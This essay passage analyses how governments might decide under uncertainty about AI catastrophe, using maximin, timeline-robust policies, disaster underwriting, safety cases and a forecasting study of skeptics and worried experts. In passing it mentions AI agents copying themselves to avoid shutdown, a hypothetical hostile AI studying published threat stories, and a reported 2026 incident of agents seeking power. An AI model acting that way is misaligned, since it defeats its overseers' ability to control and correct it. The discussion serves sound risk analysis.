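Sunstein considers four objections to maximin, the first of which is that it's trivial. Of course people should remove a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. The hard cases are those where precautions mean giving up a lot, and there Rawls's second condition fails. Sunstein thinks this objection has some force, and that removing every worst case from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

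Economists have also objected that only an infinitely cautious person would use maximin. Suppose option A gives you a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life and a tiny chance of a terrible one, while option B guarantees a bad or nearly terrible life. Someone using maximin would choose B because its worst case is slightly better, which would be absurd. Sunstein replies that this example supplies the probabilities, and maximin is for people who don't have them. He accepts that the objection could work when someone can put a low upper limit on the danger. Ruth can set such a limit, so she shouldn't use maximin.

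Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have argued that people always assign probabilities to events, because we can infer those probabilities from their choices. Sunstein replies that we could do the same for his two Labradors, who make decisions about cars and strangers, but this wouldn't show that the dogs know the odds. We can always infer a probability from someone's choices, but it may not be a good basis for policy.

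Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that complete ignorance about probabilities is rare. Regulators can often say that a risk is between 1% and 5%. With a range like that, the minister would do better to use the worst-case rule or look for an option that is good enough across the whole range. But Sunstein doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10% or 60%, so he seems to think AI might be one of the rare cases of complete ignorance.

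He also points out a practical problem for a country that faces twenty possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities and twenty lesser disasters that are quite likely. If it spends heavily on removing the first possible catastrophe, it may have nothing left for a very bad event with a 90% chance of happening. The minister has to think about pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, and maximin doesn't determine how he should divide his budget among them.

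Sunstein recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. A regulator can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. She should also look at the best cases, because a new technology might produce what he calls miracles. If two options have similar worst cases but one has a far better best case, she should choose that one.

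He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be unwise. He includes AI among his examples, and adds that "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it." That's hard to reconcile with his own warnings, since the cost of too many precautions could be unknown too. He also says that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, earlier writers' examples of when to apply maximin, now look badly out of date. People who apply maximin to AI could be making the same mistake, though a few false alarms in other fields don't show that concern about AI is mistaken.

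*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, applies Sunstein's ideas to AI more directly. It uses what he calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which regulators act against a catastrophic worst case even when nobody can assign it a probability. The paper argues that this principle would justify regulating AI to reduce existential risk without conclusive evidence of the danger. This is a reasonable answer to people who want proof before governments act. But it doesn't settle which regulations to adopt, and an inspection program would need a very different justification from a permanent ban.

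### Policies that work on any timeline

In their RAND review of forecasts, Sarma and colleagues also offer advice for governments that don't know when advanced AI will arrive. They compare the situation to military planning, where defense officials prepare for a possible war before everyone agrees on its probability.

They offer four principles. Governments should treat the shift towards earlier forecasts as a real signal. They shouldn't wait for experts to agree, because the experts may go on disagreeing until events prove somebody right. They should give priority to investments that are useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring people who understand the technology and building the capacity to test AI systems. And they should time each policy according to the kind of evidence that matters for it:

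| Policy area | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | When tests show that a system has a dangerous capability, even if nobody has released it |
| Research, skills and computing | All the time, whatever the forecasts say |
| Jobs and retraining | When effects on workers become visible, using programs that governments have set up beforehand |

Some policies make sense only if advanced AI arrives on a particular timeline. Strict near-term safety rules fit a timeline in which it arrives soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs fits one in which it doesn't. Sarma and colleagues want officials to be open about the timelines they are assuming and to decide in advance what would make them reconsider. One of their examples is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. That could happen in 2027 if the recent trend in task lengths continues.

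One security proposal is for governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, since being unprepared for a dangerous capability would do much more harm than building a testing program too early. This mild form of worst-case reasoning is sensible here because testing is fairly cheap and would be useful anyway, but it would be harder to defend as a reason for a ban.

Officials would still have to decide whether something important had happened and what to do about it. Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic tripwires because AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. People argued about what each milestone meant. The minister may keep reassessing if he promises only to reassess, but if he promises to stop at a fixed threshold, he may find that he chose the wrong one.

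Their advice also helps most with the easier decisions. Almost anyone could support better testing, including Karl if it were cheap. The minister still has to decide whether to let a company train a system that his testers don't understand, and none of his options is good in every scenario. Sarma and colleagues also admit that many of these preparations wouldn't be ready on the shortest timelines.

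### Imagining disasters and pricing them

Carpenter and colleagues, who emphasized that nobody has imagined many of the possible harms from AI, propose a method for identifying them that they call dark speculation. It resembles the American government's existing practice of asking insurers to estimate their losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium across part of Atlanta, and the insurers learn the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind.

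For AI, the process would go like this:

1. An agency writes a detailed story about a disaster that hasn't happened.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimates how often such a disaster would occur and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates when real accidents happen.
4. The agency combines these results into an estimate of the total risk.
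5. It publishes the story and the estimate, and then starts on another story.

The expected yearly loss from each disaster is its yearly frequency multiplied by the average damage. If the underwriters think an AI-assisted attack on the power grid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion, it adds $1 billion a year to the total expected loss. An analyst who never writes stories about possible disasters might have only a 30% chance of thinking of this attack, so on average she would underestimate the total by $700 million a year.

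Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters so that a story doesn't seem likely just because it's vivid. A writer can describe the end of the world in convincing detail, and the underwriters can still give it a probability close to zero. This would help with the worry that clever people can argue persuasively for catastrophe whether or not it's coming. It won't help if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, and a single inflated estimate could then push a government into an unnecessary ban.

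A good story can also show where people could have prevented the disaster. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI to design a poison and spreads it on the New York subway. Someone might have stopped him at several points, such as when he asked the AI for help or got into a laboratory. The minister might find knowing these points more useful than the estimate.

The estimates would be weakest for the disasters that Ruth and Karl disagree about. Underwriters have no records of superintelligences seizing power, so their estimate would depend on judgment as much as any other p(doom) does. The method seems better suited to large but survivable disasters.

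The basic model also treats disasters as independent, though one attack could easily lead to another. A hostile AI might learn from published stories which plans people are watching for, so the agency might have to keep some of the stories secret. The agency also won't know how many stories it has missed, however many it writes.

Carpenter and colleagues warn that a regulator shouldn't adopt the harshest possible rule just because an exercise ended with the world's destruction. If the minister applied maximin to the writers' stories, his policy would depend on which writer imagined the worst outcome.

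### Checking that somebody understands the decision

A minister can follow a sensible rule and still decide badly because he doesn't understand what he's deciding. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that this is becoming more common. Developers of dangerous technology often write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In the past, a good safety case showed that its writers understood the system. Now an AI can write much of it, and developers are under pressure to release quickly, so the result may look convincing even though nobody has thought it through.

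They propose two extra documents. The first explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It covers whether the safety argument is coherent, rests on evidence, and is consistent with outside experts' views. It also covers simplifications, which are never exactly true but may be true enough for the purpose. The minister's table makes many of these, such as using two columns for the whole future of AI and a single row for all possible precautions.

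The decision-maker writes the second document, which states that she personally understands enough to decide. She has to understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, what depends on the decision, and why she faces this choice rather than another. She shows that she can reason about each of these, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. She might have to defend the safety case without help from an AI, or find the flaw in a plausible AI-written answer. She can rely on experts for parts of the argument, but she must say where she does so and why she trusts them.

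She also lists what she doesn't understand and notes whether her decision depends on each item. She can leave an item alone if the decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, she must come to understand it, give good reasons for relying on someone else, or refuse to decide.

Barrett and colleagues found that they could apply the method to both cases they tried: an imaginary robot manufacturer that wanted to use an AI to write its software, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but didn't give them to anyone, so there's no evidence yet that people who pass make better decisions. Someone also has to judge how much understanding is enough, and for a system more capable than any person, perhaps nobody has enough. Barrett and colleagues think this would be worth knowing in itself.

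If the minister made such a list, the −60 should be near the top. He chose caution largely because he assumed that precautions would prevent most of the damage, and he may have no good reason to believe that. Under the proposal, he should find out whether they would, rely on someone who has good grounds for an answer, or refuse to decide. But companies are already building AI, and they will continue if he refuses to decide.

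## How the small-probability view differs from AI skepticism

At the start, Ruth and Karl both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1%. If the minister saw only that number, he might think they agreed. But their views differ on four points:

| | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the 1% | She can't rule out that AI is hazardous | He thinks the arguments for catastrophe fail, but he might have made a mistake |
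| Resilience | Low, because one good test could move her a long way | High, because most test results don't bear on his reasons |
| Threshold for acting | A precaution has to be worth its cost at her current estimate | He wants to see a real danger, or a precaution that is useful anyway |
| What would change her or his mind | Evidence about whether AI is hazardous | A flaw in his reasons |

### Two kinds of 1%

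The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, uses a six-sided die to separate two questions. You know that one side has a star and two don't, but you don't know what is on the other three. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1 in 6 is a reasonable answer, because you know of only one star. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say 4 in 6, because four sides could have one.

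CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, and that people could report two numbers, called Belief and Plausibility. If Karl gave 1% for both and Ruth gave 0.1% and 5%, the minister would see that she knows much less than Karl thinks he does. The minister would still need a rule for turning Ruth's two numbers into a decision.

A 1% estimate like Karl's requires an argument, and people who dismiss AI risk don't always have one. Price criticizes an editorial in the journal *Nature* that described the worries of leading AI scientists, such as Stuart Russell, as "fearmongering narratives". He objects that *Nature* had no comparable group of experts behind the opposite view and couldn't have been certain enough to dismiss Russell's, though he doesn't claim that Russell is right.

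The editorial also complained that talk of all-powerful machines draws attention away from real problems, so readers couldn't be sure whether it was calling the risk negligible or just less important. Similarly, when other philosophers dismiss AI risk, Chappell usually can't tell whether they are confident that the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't.

### What a warning sign would do

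Suppose Ruth simplifies her view to two hypotheses. She gives 10% credence to the hypothesis that AI is hazardous, in which case there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and 90% to the hypothesis that AI is safe, in which case there is no chance. Her overall probability of catastrophe is then 1%.

Researchers are about to test whether AI agents will copy themselves to outside computers to avoid being shut down. Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that they will if AI is hazardous and a 5% chance if it is safe. Imagine 1,000 worlds that match her beliefs. AI is hazardous in 100 of them, and the agents copy themselves in 50 of those. It is safe in the other 900, and the agents copy themselves in 45 of those. So if the agents copy themselves, the chance that AI is hazardous is 50 in 95, or about 53%. If they don't, it is 50 in 905, or about 5.5%.

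| Result | Chance of this result, according to Ruth | Ruth's new estimate | Karl's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign appears | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1% |
| The sign doesn't appear | 90.5% | 0.55% | 1% |

Ruth's two possible estimates average 1% when she weights each by its probability. They have to, because if she expected the test to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already.

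Karl keeps his estimate at 1% because he thinks the sign is equally likely whether or not AI is hazardous. Perhaps he expects any AI to do odd things in artificial tests. His 1% is the chance that his reasoning contains a mistake, and this test doesn't check his reasoning. He isn't necessarily being stubborn, since he might change his estimate a lot if somebody found a flaw in one of his arguments or a different test contradicted it.

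Research and monitoring are worth more to Ruth because they can change what she does. Suppose a precaution would cost the American government $10 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk. If the government values the loss from a catastrophe at $3.3 quadrillion, as before, the precaution is worth only $3.3 trillion at a risk of 1%, so both would reject it today.

If the warning sign appeared, the precaution would be worth about $17.4 trillion to Ruth, and buying it would leave her $7.4 trillion better off. She thinks there's a 9.5% chance that the sign will appear, so she should be willing to spend up to about $700 billion on the test. Karl would reject the precaution whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to him as evidence about catastrophe.

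The test is valuable to Ruth only if the result arrives in time to affect a decision she hasn't already made. The $10 billion program from earlier, which removes 1% of the risk, is worth paying for whether the risk is 0.55% or 5.3%, so she doesn't need to wait for a test before funding it.

### Can Karl ignore a 1% risk?

That program breaks even at a risk of about 0.03%. If Karl really believes the risk is 1%, he can't reject the program just by calling himself a skeptic.

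He could argue that the program would remove less of the risk than Ruth thinks. She can describe the danger behind her 1%, so researchers can work on it, but his 1% comes from mistakes he hasn't found, and he doesn't know what research would help if he turned out to be wrong. If he thinks the program would remove only 0.01% of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 3%, and he can reasonably turn the program down. Otherwise, he needs a probability far below 1% to justify turning it down.

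Some people assign a very low probability to AI catastrophe and still support taking some action. Vasco Grilo, who put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at 1 in 10 million, told Chappell that he very much agrees there should be some investigation and some precautions, but he doesn't think doing more is urgent.

David Mathers thinks AGI probably won't arrive within ten years, but that even a 0.5% chance of it would be worth worrying about. He wants society to spend something on the risk, yet he gives his own money to animal welfare. Chappell leans towards a 1% estimate for all existential risks combined, and he calls for urgent research and precautions on AI. A reader couldn't infer what either of them wants done from a probability or a label alone.

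### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

The best evidence about how skeptics and worried people differ comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 people, in which the two groups gave the median estimates of 0.12% and 20% cited earlier. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

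The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the institute's earlier tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them. Because the organizers chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

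Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. They read, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. By the end, both groups could describe the other side's arguments well, but their estimates had hardly changed. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously.

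The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Ruth does, as extinction or a collapse in which the population or the world economy stays tiny for at least a million years. A future where billions of people live permanently under AI control wouldn't count. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the study, suggested that extinction might be only a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI. Some of the skeptics could therefore have given higher probabilities under Ruth's definition.

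The labels also fit the numbers only loosely. At the end, the highest estimate among the skeptics was 2%, and the lowest in the other group was 2.4%. One skeptic said that a 1% risk is high. Another thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. On whether to act, these two skeptics are closer to Ruth than to Karl.

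### What would change their minds by 2030?

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might explain the disagreement. Most of the questions they chose would have answers by 2030. The participants gave the probability of each event, and their probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it happened. These are some of the medians:

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of the event | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Worried group: chance of the event | Worried group: risk if it happens |
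|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI kills people in two separate events, the second worse than the first | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 3% | 0.09% | 5% | 9% |
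| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

The skeptics would respond to demonstrations of danger but ignore a theoretical solution to alignment, which the worried group would find very reassuring. Each group would also learn a lot from people like themselves. If superforecasters became much more worried, the median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but if leading alignment researchers became much less worried, the median skeptic's estimate wouldn't change.

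These answers come from a small number of people, and some are unstable. The worried group's median estimate of the risk of AI killing people in two events was 17% when they had about an hour to think, but 37% on a ten-minute version of the question.

Even the METR question, which did the most to bring the groups together, would resolve little of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a skeptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.2% and a worried participant who puts it at 22.9%. Once both know the answer, the gap between them should shrink on average from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%, mainly because METR would probably find nothing and the worried participant would become slightly less worried.

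Part of the reason is that someone with a very low estimate has to expect that most news won't change it much. If a skeptic at 0.1% thought she had more than a 10% chance of soon being at 1%, the average of her possible future estimates would be above 0.1%. The study also didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, which might change their estimates more.

A skeptic whom the study calls Flint comes closest to Karl. Flint's estimate started at 1.1% and would rise to only 1.3% if METR concluded that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The median skeptic would increase their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. So Flint shared Ruth's estimate but, like Karl, would barely change it. Some skeptics with much lower estimates would react to a warning sign more as Ruth would.

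### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups' answers were much closer when the organizers asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low average well-being.

| Period | Skeptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
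| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The figures are medians, so the periods don't add up to the totals.)

Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. But the skeptics expected AI to become the main force shaping the future much later. Their median date was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group, and three skeptics answered "never". The skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

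Many of these skeptics therefore seem to think that AI is dangerous but that the danger will develop slowly. That's a very different view from thinking that the arguments for catastrophe fail, and it gives them a reason to care about safety research now if that research takes a long time. The agreement is weaker evidence, because nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead and many participants stressed how little confidence they had in their long-term answers.

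### What has happened to the questions since?

Most of the questions won't be resolved until 2030, so nobody knows yet which group answered them better. The study's code and data, published by the Forecasting Research Institute as *adversarial-collab*, include each participant's conditional forecasts. Once the questions are resolved, anyone will be able to check whether participants changed their minds as they had predicted.

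One question is whether a developer will try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of its own after the system seeks power, which includes autonomous hacking. The answer already looks debatable. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to count as seeking power, and OpenAI contained its agents, but people could argue about whether it disabled the system. The skeptics had put the chance of a yes at 5%, and the worried group had put it at 30%. Even a yes would raise the median skeptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

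The attack doesn't settle the METR question. METR investigated how the agents behaved and collaborated, which is different from concluding that a model could gather resources and keep itself running in the outside world. AI systems have also begun to solve research problems in mathematics, but a positive answer to the question about AI solving new mathematical problems would have raised the median skeptic's estimate only to 0.12%.

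### Can anything count against "I can't rule it out"?

Karl might say that no evidence could refute Ruth's view. If AI behaves badly, she can say she was right to worry, and if it behaves well, she can say the danger is still to come. People could use a claim like that to demand any precaution.

Yarrow Bouchard's earlier point supports part of this objection, since a decade without superintelligence would barely count against someone who gave it a 2% chance.

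High probabilities are easier to test. Suppose one person gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving in each decade and another gives it 0.002%. After five decades without it, the evidence would favor the lower estimate by nearly 100 to 1. But waiting will hardly ever show that a small probability was too high, so the objection is strongest against people like Ruth.

Ruth therefore has to commit to something she can check sooner, by stating in advance which results would lower her estimate and by how much. She did this in the example, where one clean test lowers her estimate to 0.55%. Four independent clean tests would lower it below 0.1%, which is outside Chappell's range. Four runs of the same test on the same model wouldn't be independent, because a model that fooled the researchers once could fool them again.

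If Ruth discounts a clean test on the grounds that a hazardous AI would have hidden its behavior, she must also discount the warning sign, because she should have given it a much lower chance of appearing in the first place. Suppose she now puts that chance at 10% if AI is hazardous, instead of 50%. A clean test then lowers her estimate only to 0.95%, and the warning sign raises it only to 1.8%.

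She also has to decide beforehand which way the evidence points, because afterward she could interpret it either way. Rosenberg and colleagues asked all 22 participants what they would think if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said they would be more worried about AI, eight said they would be less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would mean AI was dangerously powerful, and others thought it would mean people could control AI.

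Karl should likewise tell the minister which findings would raise his estimate. A decade without a catastrophe can't show that his estimate was too low, and if he dismisses every worrying test result as artificial, his view is no easier to refute than Ruth's. The median skeptic in the study named such a finding, which would raise the estimate tenfold.

This means that someone could argue Ruth out of her initial 1%, but it doesn't show that she was right to start there. For that, she still needs the reasons she gave earlier for taking the pessimistic models seriously.

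Ruth does not demand every precaution, since she has already rejected one that costs $10 trillion. She could reject it because she had put a number on the probability of catastrophe. Someone who says only that catastrophe is possible can't tell which precautions are too expensive.

*Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* proposes a further check on hypotheses that combine small probabilities with enormous stakes. Before letting one sway us, we should be confident of a lower limit on its probability and look for other hypotheses that matter at least as much, given their stakes and probabilities. The paper's example is a theory beyond quantum physics that might give machines a great advantage in computing. We would have to ask how likely it is that such a theory exists, that anyone will find it within 50 years, and that people could use it. For AI, the same check would require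 Ruth to consider whether a precaution could itself lead to a catastrophe.

### Which policies could both accept?

Ruth and Karl could both support the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favor, which would be useful even if AI never threatened humanity. They could also agree on testing AI systems, Ruth to find out whether AI is hazardous and Karl to find security holes before criminals do.

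Some skeptics could also accept an expensive policy that takes effect only after a warning sign, because they doubt that the government will ever have to pay for it. Suppose a government promises to spend $1 trillion on safety if METR concludes that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The median skeptic in the study thought this had a 1% chance of happening, and so would expect the promise to cost $10 billion. The median worried participant would expect it to cost $250 billion.

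Karl might still refuse, because he wouldn't think the warning justified the spending. Ruth might worry that the catastrophe would come without a warning. They could also disagree about whether the condition had been met, as people could about the Hugging Face attack.

They disagree more sharply about preparations that are worthwhile only if they might be needed. Ruth would want the government to have the legal power to stop a dangerous training run, and inspectors to enforce the order, before any warning sign appears. Karl would worry that officials could misuse this power, and he doesn't expect them ever to need it. They would probably also disagree about funding years of research on aligning superintelligence.

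If countries enforced an immediate international pause for at least six months, the worried group's median estimate would be 9%, while the skeptics' would fall only from 0.1% to 0.09%. (Those figures partly reflect what a pause would reveal about the world, so they don't measure how much it would reduce the risk.) At 1%, Ruth might still agree with Karl that a pause now would remove too little risk to justify its drawbacks. On that policy, she would disagree with people who hold the high-probability view, unless the next test showed a warning sign.
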